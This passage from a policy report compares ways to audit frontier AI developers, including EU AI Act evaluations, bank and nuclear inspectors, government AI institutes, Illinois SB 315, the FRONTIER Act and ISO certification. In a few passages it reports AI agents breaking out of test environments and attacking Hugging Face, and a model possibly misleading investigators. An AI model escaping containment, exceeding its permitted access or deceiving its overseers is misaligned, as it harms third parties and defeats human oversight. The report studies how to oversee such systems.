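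The European Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, contains the detailed rules. The Commission can find experts through public procurement or an open call, from which it may compile a standing list. It can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with others, any earlier evaluations for the Commission, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

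That look-back could count against the best-qualified candidates. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with developers, and the regulation counts contracts with any provider, including one whose model is not under evaluation. But the Commission only has to take such contracts into account, so it can still appoint an expert who has them. It will probably have to fairly often, since few people have tested frontier models without a developer's cooperation.

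The Commission can demand much more access than any of the voluntary agreements of 2026 provide. This may include source code, the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves), the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Anthropic and OpenAI decide what their invited evaluators may see, whereas the Commission itself specifies what it wants and by when. The provider may not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation.

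The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions, work out what the evaluators suspect, and correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in sales could owe as much as €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. In urgent cases, if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage, the Commission can act before opening formal proceedings and may keep a model off the market. But Article 92 does not provide for unannounced office searches, so officials have to know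 what to ask for.

The developer has little power over an expert whom the Commission appoints. It can submit objections, but the Commission may remove the expert because of them only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the legal criteria. The July regulation's only other grounds for dismissal are serious doubts about the expert's independence and failure to protect confidential information.

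However, the public may learn less from such an expert than from METR. Experts must keep business secrets confidential, and the regulation gives them no right to publish their own report. Their findings go to an authority that can act on them, and the public depends on that authority to disclose them.

### The scientific panel

The Commission also takes advice from a scientific panel of 60 experts, whom it appointed on 1 June 2026. Their fields of experience include frontier AI and technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* adds that they serve renewable two-year terms and that every EU country has at least one member. No country may have more than three, and at least 80 percent of the experts must come from the EU, the European Economic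 Area or the European Free Trade Association, which leaves at most 12 places for everyone else, including Americans and Britons. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at the University of Cambridge.

The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. Under Article 92, the AI Office may investigate a systemic risk without an alert and may decline to evaluate a model after receiving one. Alerts and investigations are therefore less closely tied than The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) implies by describing an alert as triggering the Commission's investigative powers. A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider, but the Commission decides whether to do so.

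Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so they don't represent an employer or a government. The Act requires them to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, to take no instructions from anyone and to publish a declaration of interests. These rules deal well with a member who has shares in a developer or a contract with one, but less well with a member who hopes to work for a developer later, because members don't declare such hopes.

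A less obvious conflict could arise if the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate a model after that member helped raise an alert about it. Nothing in the July regulation prevents this. The member would know the subject well, but would also be checking their own warning. The Commission could avoid this by appointing someone who took no part in the alert.

### Requests, but no known evaluation

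So far the Commission has mostly asked for information. It sent its first formal requests in late August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, argues in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that this title understated them. One set covered security, outside evaluations and how models are monitored after release. Mondaq reports that another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The AI Office also launched a whistleblower channel, so a developer's employees can reach a regulator without going through an evaluator their employer invited.

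In October the Commission turned to the incidents in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments, and on 6 November it sent both companies further questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission did so because it still lacked an overall picture despite the companies' incident reports, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A regulator that relies on a company's own reports will miss whatever the company has missed, which is one reason for it to test models directly.

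The scientific panel helped write the questions about these incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, says the questions covered every breach of containment, any effect on the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It does not mention a qualified alert.

It is uncertain whether the Act applies to these incidents. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers contested its scope. The Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. In a Commission official's view, the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's powers would not cover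 the period before release, when an auditor of a safety case could do the most good.

Three civil society groups and their supporters want the Commission to move faster. Their open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), urged it to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*) that formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI might begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

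The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has also tested frontier models, but apparently by agreement. *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (Euronews, 2026) reports that ENISA received Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners did. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (AFP, 2026) says that Brussels had been negotiating for it. ENISA waited only about a week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026). Anthropic had reasons for caution, since it had released Mythos 5 only to approved organisations. Still, the developers seem to have set the timetable, even though by then the Commission could have demanded access for its own evaluation.

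### Inspectors who stay on site

An evaluation under Article 92 is temporary. Regulators of banks and nuclear plants go further and station their own staff inside the companies they supervise.

The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones year-round. Examiners can look into any of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The banks fund the agency through compulsory fees, but they cannot choose their examiners. The public sees very little of this work, because examination reports are confidential.

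The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. The plant's owner must give them office space and the same immediate access as a regular employee. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The inspectors have the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised to evaluators, but the plant's owner cannot withdraw theirs.

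Inspectors who share a building with a company's staff for years tend to become friendly with them, and may start to see problems as the company does. The usual remedy is to rotate inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long limited them to seven years at one plant, and American bank regulators generally replace the lead examiner of a large bank after about five years. A 2004 law added a one-year cooling-off period, during which a senior examiner may not take a job at a bank they recently examined. Congress passed it after a Senate investigation of Riggs Bank, which had hired its own former lead examiner.

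Rotating examiners between banks does little good if their deference comes from the regulator's own managers. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had failed to prevent the financial crisis. Beim found that they were too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up inside their own organisation.

Rotation would be harder still in AI because there are so few frontier developers. An inspector who leaves OpenAI after several years might have to go next to Anthropic or Google, knowing a good deal about OpenAI's unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly raised this fear in their talks with evaluators. A public inspector can face prosecution for leaking secrets, which should reassure the companies somewhat. The regulator could also bring inspectors back to headquarters between postings, but it would then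 need more inspectors.

### Institutes that need the developer's consent

The UK AI Security Institute has no such powers. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute entitles it to see a model or obliges a developer to answer its questions, so a developer that refuses commits no offence. The government set it up in November 2023, around the time that leading developers agreed in principle to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had yet to give the institute that access. Cooperation has improved since.

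The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is in a similar position. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards but does not regulate companies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The centre can publish its findings, subject to those agreements, or warn other parts of the government, but it cannot order a developer to delay a release.

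Voluntary testing by a government body has some advantages. A developer may be more candid with testers who cannot fine it, and can show them a model months before any legal duty would apply. Government testers can also draw on classified information about weapons and hostile states that a private evaluator may never see, and their salaries don't depend on the developer.

Auditors appointed by government still need the developer to give them access, so they face the same implicit pressure over access as private evaluators, but not the financial pressure. Of the six powers over an auditor, the developer loses the power to pay and the power to select the individual testers. It keeps much of its control over scope and access, and it can end the relationship.

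### A private auditor whom the state assigns

A state could also leave audits to private firms but choose which firm audits each developer. Developers would pay a levy into a fund, and a public authority would keep a list of suitable auditors and assign one to each developer. The fund would pay the auditor at a rate fixed in advance. The auditor would report to the authority, which would also decide whether to use that auditor again.

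If each developer reimburses the actual cost of its own audit, it can put pressure on the audit by disputing the auditor's hours. A levy based on a developer's size avoids this because it doesn't depend on how long the audit takes.

The levy would also have to cover computing. The Next Web puts the API credits that OpenAI supplied for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack at about $400,000. The investigators used the credits to run a model from the same family as the attacking models, and could not rule out that it had misled them. An assigned auditor with its own budget could have used a rival developer's model to check some of the results.

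Stein, Gandhi and colleagues studied how nine industries divide audits between public and private bodies. They expect auditors chosen by the company to be lenient so that they are chosen again, and auditors appointed by the state to compete on quality. Their paper, *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), adds that public tendering is inflexible and that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest in practice, for example because they also do consulting work. An appointed auditor might still hope to sell other services to the developer or be hired by it, so the appointing authority would need to forbid both for some time before and after the audit.

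The authority would also need a way to decide which auditors to list. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a scoring system that the AI Office is developing for evaluators that developers hire. The criteria include expertise and freedom from a provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. An authority could use similar criteria for the auditors it assigns.

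### Which audits should a public body run?

Few people propose that officials should do all the auditing. Stein and colleagues offer criteria for dividing the work, drawn mainly from American industries such as aviation, nuclear power, telecommunications and finance.

One method for choosing an auditor starts with how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if the risks are poorly understood, third parties could suffer serious harm, the company's claims are expensive to verify, or the auditor has to see sensitive information. Under this method, highly critical audits call for a public body or an auditor it appoints. For less critical audits, efficiency matters more, so the choice depends on how many audits are needed and who has the staff, skills and access to do them. A public body can handle a few large companies more easily than thousands of small ones. The last step is to choose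 the type of auditor whose strengths fit these needs.

In aviation, for example, public bodies are heavily involved in developing the audit and in collecting and judging the evidence. Radio devices can do less harm and there are a huge number of them, so private auditors collect and judge the security evidence while public bodies check the auditors.

Stein and colleagues apply the criteria to AI and recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security, especially where testers need to look inside the model or use more than ordinary access. Private auditors under public oversight could handle most governance and security audits, as well as tests that only require asking the model questions. Governance and security audits are more standardised, and people in other industries already know how to do them.

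An audit of a safety case is hard to place in this division. It resembles a governance audit because much of the work is reading documents and checking procedures. But Stein and colleagues consider it safe to let a company select its auditor only when the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised. Neither condition holds for the claim that a chatbot cannot help a novice build a biological weapon. By Stein and colleagues' criteria, a public body or its appointee should judge that argument, even if private firms collect some of the evidence.

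The criteria rest on limited evidence. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tend to be more involved where criticality and market concentration are high, but they studied only nine cases. They did not measure whether the audits worked, and assumed that an arrangement is likely to be effective if it suits the conditions in its industry. Scandals, lobbying and historical accident also shape who audits an industry, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Their findings are therefore better evidence of how governments usually divide audit work than of how they should divide it.

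### Does political pressure replace commercial pressure?

A government-appointed auditor no longer has to please the developer, but it may come under pressure from the government. Ministers have already changed the mandates of both English-speaking institutes.

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. The department that houses the institute therefore had an interest in good relations with a company whose models the institute tests.

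The changes in the United States were sharper. In March 2025 Wired reported that the government had removed references to AI safety and fairness from its instructions for scientists working with the US institute, and had asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department gave the institute its present name and told it to evaluate dangerous capabilities and foreign AI systems, and to guard against burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments. Having to protect American technology from foreign regulation makes it awkward for the institute to judge whether an American developer's safety case is good enough.

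These changes affected what the institutes study, but they are not evidence that a minister made either institute alter a finding. Both institutes kept their work on weapons and cyberattacks. Under the new mandates, they could still have audited the chatbot's biological safety case, but not a claim about unfair treatment of users. Governments, like developers, can avoid an unwelcome finding by narrowing the scope of the work, and they can do so for every developer at once.

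Commercial pressure can also reach a public auditor through the political officials it answers to, even if the audited company doesn't select or pay the auditor. In 2001 staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspected cracks in the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and prepared to order the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The agency let the plant run until February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the reactor's lid. The agency's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to limit the owner's financial losses.

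Political pressure on auditors can still be easier to challenge than pressure from a developer. The British and American governments announced the new mandates, so critics could object, whereas a developer can narrow a private contract without telling anyone. A minister also seldom has as much to gain from one favourable report as the company waiting to release the model. The difference shrinks when a government treats its leading developer as a national asset.

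A legislature can protect an auditor by writing its mandate into law, giving its leaders fixed terms and limiting the grounds for dismissal. Neither institute has these protections, and even a regulator that has them may not be secure. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve five-year terms, and the law allows the president to remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without citing any of these grounds.

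The European Commission is harder for one national government to control, but it has political interests of its own. Bloomberg notes that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen relations with the United States, whose president accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. There is no evidence that this has deterred the Commission. But under the Act the AI Office "may" evaluate a model but does not have to, so the Commission could let a trade dispute influence that decision without breaking the law.

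## How would auditors hired by the developer but answerable to a regulator work?

For decades, banks have hired and paid auditors who owe legal duties to a regulator. Such an auditor breaks the law if it hides a serious finding from the regulator, even if the client wants it hidden. Illinois has ordered annual audits of frontier AI developers starting in 2028, but it uses few of the available legal tools for making auditors answerable to a regulator. A bill in Congress would use more of these tools.

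### Six legal devices

A regulator that must approve each appointment can reject an auditor with too little expertise or too many ties to the developer. The developer can still propose the most lenient candidate it thinks the regulator will accept, so approval works best when the regulator knows the candidates' earlier work.

Under direct delivery, the auditor sends its report to the regulator no later than to the company. This makes it harder for the company to get a finding removed first, but it could still do so because companies usually see drafts. In 2014 the accounting firm PwC paid $25 million to settle with the New York Department of Financial Services. The department had found that PwC watered down a report on the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ, at the bank's urging, before regulators received it. Some regulators therefore also ask for the drafts.

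A duty to disclose serious findings to the regulator covers what the auditor learns between reports. Britain imposed one on bank auditors in 1994, three years after the collapse of BCCI, a bank where fraud was widespread. Auditors had already been allowed to go to the regulator, but a duty lets them tell an angry client that they had no choice, instead of having to justify their decision. The duty is weak unless the law defines "serious" closely, because otherwise the auditor decides what counts and could lose the client by reporting it.

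A ban on gagging clauses cancels any contract term that would stop the auditor from talking to the regulator, and ideally also protects the auditor from lawsuits for breach of confidence. The ban doesn't have to let the auditor talk to journalists, so the developer's trade secrets can stay within government.

The auditor may also need protection from dismissal. Under EU law, a company can dismiss its financial auditor only on proper grounds, and a disagreement about accounting treatment or audit procedure does not count. This rule does little to protect an auditor whose contract runs out. A legislature could address that by fixing a term of several years, or by requiring the company to explain to the regulator why it wants a new auditor.

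Finally, the regulator can have access to the auditor's working papers, which are the notes, test results and drafts behind a report. They show whether a finding was removed between the first draft and the last, and let someone else repeat a test. An auditor who expects the regulator to read them will probably be more careful about removing findings.

### Illinois SB 315

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect in January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, it is the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

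Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose its auditor without anyone's approval. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act has no cooling-off period and no limit on how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer.

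The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks. This is mostly a compliance review, but the auditor could also examine the developer's claims about catastrophic risk, because the same rules forbid materially false or misleading statements about it. For example, an auditor could ask whether a developer misled the public by claiming that its chatbot could not help anyone build a biological weapon. A developer that made the claim reasonably and in good faith would not have broken the rule.

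The reporting line to the state is weak because the auditor reports to the developer and has no duty to tell the state anything. The developer then has 30 days to redact the report, publish it with a summary, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If officials ask to see the report, the Act entitles them only to a redacted version, so they learn roughly what anyone can learn from the developer's website. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests in case officials come to hold them, although it sets out no procedure for officials to obtain either.

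The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but may impose confidentiality requirements and restrict note-taking and copying. The Act makes no exception to the confidentiality requirements for conversations with the state. Its whistleblower protections cover employees who deal with safety risks, but do not mention auditors. The Act also does not stop a developer from replacing an auditor after an unfavorable report.

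A developer that skips the audit or violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. A company with $20 billion in annual sales takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. The publicity would probably hurt more than the fine, but that depends on what the developer leaves unredacted. The Act does require the developer to describe and justify its redactions.

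### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill in July 2026 that contains two checks. The first is an annual compliance audit much like Illinois's. The second, for the very largest developers, assesses whether their safety measures are good enough. The table compares both with Illinois's audit, using the bill's July text.

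| | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over $500 million in revenue a year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who selects | Developer | Developer | Developer, from bodies the Commerce Department has licensed |
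| Who receives the full report | Developer | Developer, which must send the regulator an unredacted copy | Regulator and developer at the same time |
| What the public sees | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report; officials can have the redactions reviewed |
| What independence means | No financial interest either way; fee not tied to the result | No financial interest either way; fee not tied to the result | Independence from the AI industry, under rules the regulator would write |
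| Maximum penalty for the developer | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is unclear about who sees the full compliance audit. One clause gives officials access to the redacted report, while another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If Congress kept the second clause, federal officials would see far more than officials in Illinois.

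The adequacy assessment is closer to an audit of a safety case. An independent verification organization (IVO), a term California's law also uses, would examine the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards and decide whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For the chatbot, the IVO would weigh useful answers for millions of people against a small chance of an epidemic, and reasonable assessors could disagree about which is greater.

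Supporters like this flexibility. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing the risks of frontier AI, partly because it would license assessors instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Standards written in 2026 might be useless by 2028, but until standards exist, the regulator will find it hard to show that an IVO was too lenient.

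An IVO would have to report at least every six months. If it concludes between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for example because it discovers that a new model can coach novices through a laboratory step they used to fail, it has seven days to tell both the Under Secretary and the developer. The developer then has seven days to reply with its plans, and the IVO has another seven to give an opinion on whether they are adequate. The developer must send the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's opinion within 21 days of receiving the report. If the IVO decides that the danger is imminent, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model.

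The bill would also give the regulator access to unredacted reports and the materials behind them. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. This would serve as a back-check, which repeats part of an audit to see whether the first auditor reported truthfully. A developer could impose only narrow confidentiality requirements on an IVO, to protect trade secrets and business information, and the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access.

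However, the bill does not protect an IVO from dismissal. The Under Secretary would license IVOs but not approve each developer's choice of IVO, so a developer unhappy with a strict one could switch to another licence holder. The July text does not require the developer to give the regulator a reason for switching, though the Under Secretary could perhaps add that requirement by regulation.

The main risk to an IVO would be losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if the models the IVO had verified turned out not to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives an IVO a good reason to put its doubts in writing. It would face less risk in court. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting anything material, but the fines in the same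 section apply only to developers. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

Revocation is a credible threat only if other IVOs can take over the work. A regulator that has licensed only two or three might hesitate to lose one. The bill asks the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on the size of the IVO market and its independence from the AI industry. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, takes this as a sign that the bill's drafters remember the lessons of finance.

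OpenAI has backed the audit requirement without endorsing the rest of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had supported a federal audit mandate. Its support is less surprising than support for a government inspector would be, because under the July text OpenAI would still choose and pay its assessor, although it would lose the power to read the report first.

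### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and was also referred to the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the Act. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of that Congress in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

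The federal bill is being revised. The July version would have barred states from imposing their own new audit duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) listed the Illinois law among those it would block. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revision that would preserve state laws that are more protective. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

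The revision would override weaker state laws, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are weaker. Illinois's law could be hard to classify because its audits would cover some companies that spend too little on AI to fall under the federal bill, but its officials would receive less of each report.

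### New York dropped its audits

New York's RAISE Act requires no third-party audit. The original bill made large developers hire auditors and send yearly reports to the Attorney General, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Accounts differ on when the audit requirement was dropped. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still listed an annual audit among its requirements. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments that set the current text, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

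Large developers still have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The amended Act gives the Department of Financial Services, the agency that penalised PwC, broad powers to write and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes. Nobody has tested whether those powers include ordering audits. A developer could fairly argue that the legislature had considered audits and left them out.

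### The EU's Code of Practice

In the EU, outside evaluators' findings reach the regulator through the developer. The European Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 as a way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories whose models carry systemic risk promise to use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search.

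Before releasing such a model, the developer sends the AI Office a report on its risks and safeguards. The report must include or link to any available reports from outside evaluators and explain how the developer chose them. If the developer used no outside evaluators, it must justify that. The AI Office therefore learns who did the testing and usually what they found, which is more than the voluntary agreements of 2026 guarantee to any regulator.

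But the developer has to pass on evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the developer usually wrote those obligations. A developer that cited its own contract to withhold a bad report would have a poor excuse, since it could waive the clause. The Commission could also demand the report under its powers to request information, if it knew the report existed. The Code lets evaluators control the publication of their findings, but it neither requires them to contact the AI Office nor protects them if the developer stops inviting them. The developer publishes a summary of its own report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

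### Skilled-person reviews in British finance

British financial regulators have used privately paid reviewers for more than two decades. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority order a report on a bank or other financial firm from a "skilled person", usually an accounting, consulting or law firm. The regulator typically does so when it suspects a problem, and it decides what the report must cover.

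If the firm hires the reviewer, the regulator has to nominate or approve the choice. Since 2013 the regulator has also been able to hire the reviewer directly and bill the firm. Firms still sign most of the contracts, but the regulator can take over the appointment if it doubts a firm's good faith, without a new law or agency.

The FCA's rules also dictate some terms of the firm's contract with the reviewer. The firm must waive any duty of confidentiality that would stop the reviewer from informing the FCA. It must require the reviewer to cooperate with the FCA and to report possible breaches of material significance without waiting for the final report. The FCA can ask for the reviewer's working papers and any drafts the firm has seen. It can enforce these terms in court, and the firm cannot change or cancel them without the FCA's consent. A regulator could fairly easily require similar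 terms for AI audits, because Anthropic and OpenAI already negotiate detailed contracts with their evaluators.

The FCA commissioned 47 such reviews in the year to March 2023 and 83 the year after. Together they generally cost the firms tens of millions of pounds a year, so a typical review costs hundreds of thousands. The largest cost several million. These sums would be trivial for a frontier developer. A shortage of reviewers who understand the models would be more likely than cost to limit how many reviews a regulator could commission.

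An auditor's findings may lead to little if the regulator lacks the power to act on them, as happened with the review of Royal Bank of Scotland's Global Restructuring Group. The group dealt with small businesses in financial difficulty, many of which accused the bank of making their troubles worse. The consultancy Promontory, paid by the bank, examined the group's conduct as a skilled person and gave the FCA a damning report in 2016. The FCA published only a summary, and Parliament's Treasury Committee released the full text in February 2018. That July the FCA announced that it could not discipline the bank for the group's conduct, because most lending to businesses fell outside its powers.

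### Audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest precedent for yearly audits of technology companies. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce the risks its service creates for society.

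The platform chooses the auditor and must give it access to relevant data and premises, answer its questions and avoid unduly influencing the audit. For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments or negative. If the overall opinion is positive with comments or negative, the auditor recommends improvements, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. The platform sends the full report to the European Commission and a national regulator, and publishes a version without confidential information within three months.

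The Commission can also question the auditors and fine them if they answer falsely. Platforms that break the Act can be fined up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. The company, not the auditor, sends the regulator the full report, and the Act does not require the regulator to approve the auditor.

The platforms published their first audits in late 2024. The auditors found that the companies met many of their duties, but most of the platforms still received a negative overall opinion, because under the Commission's rules one negative conclusion is enough. This is some evidence that auditors will criticise a company that chose and paid them. The evidence is not strong, because a negative opinion can rest on a minor fault, such as a missing item in a transparency report, and causes little embarrassment when most other platforms have one too.

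In 2021, before any audits took place, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argued that auditors could be captured because so few platforms would buy their services. The market for frontier AI audits has even fewer buyers. For a year before and after an audit, the Act bars the auditor from selling the platform other services related to the matters under audit, but it allows unrelated ones. EY, for example, carried out first-round audits for Google and Meta while also auditing the accounts of both parent companies. An EY partner who upset either company over content moderation could put a much larger account at risk. There is no evidence that any EY partner held back for this reason.

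Critics have also found the content of the reports disappointing. The Act does not precisely define words such as "reasonable" and "effective", and auditors often started from benchmarks that the platforms had written. An auditor of a safety case would be similarly tempted to start from the developer's definition of "meaningful help". Some auditors also declined to reach conclusions about duties that the Commission was investigating, so they said least about some of the most disputed conduct.

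The Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million, on X in December 2025. It had opened the investigation two years earlier, before any platform had published an audit.

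## How would accredited auditors work?

An authority can also check auditors in advance, accredit those that are fit for the work and mostly stay out of individual audits. The developer then chooses and pays an accredited auditor. Certification already works this way for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI risks. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had met the standard. Schellman, an American assessment firm, issued the certificate. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a non-profit, had accredited Schellman to do so.

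### From standard to certificate

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish one standard for the developer and another for its auditor. An accreditor such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) checks the auditor against the auditor's standard. The auditor then checks the developer against the developer's standard and issues a certificate that customers can rely on without vetting the auditor themselves.

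To assess an auditor, an accreditor reads its procedures, reviews some of its past files and watches its staff conduct an audit. The accreditor returns periodically and can suspend or withdraw the accreditation. It doesn't repeat the audits, so accreditation shows that the auditor can do this type of work and has rules for handling conflicts of interest, but not that a particular report is right.

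The certificate's meaning also depends on what the standard used in the audit covers. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and correct failures. For the chatbot that supposedly cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, an auditor could confirm that the developer has a procedure for assessing biological risk and follows it. As in a compliance review, the auditor would not have to decide whether the procedure would detect a dangerous model.

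Auditors pay their accreditors, so accreditors can face the same pressure to please a paying client that auditors do. Since 2010, EU law has allowed each member state only one national accreditor, which may not seek profit or compete with those of other states. In the United States, auditors can choose among several competing accreditors.

### What the ISO rules say about impartiality

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is the standard for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It mostly covers what auditors must know about AI and how they should plan their audits. Its impartiality requirements build on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems.

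The general standard treats a client's fee as a potential threat to impartiality. The certifier must identify such threats, including those from its owners, contracts and sales commissions, and show how it removes or reduces them. It must also examine its sources of income and show that commercial pressure does not compromise its work. The people who carried out the audit cannot decide whether to grant the certificate.

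The strictest rules are meant to keep certifiers from reviewing their own work. A certifier may not sell advice on the management system it certifies or carry out the client's internal audits. An employee who has advised a client should normally stay off that client's audits for two years afterward.

The standard does not cap how much of a certifier's income can come from one client, and the client can change certifiers. Accreditors' international rules make switching a little harder, because the new certifier has to review the last audit report and any unresolved faults, and ask why the client wants to move. A developer with a good excuse could still leave a strict auditor.

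### California's two laws

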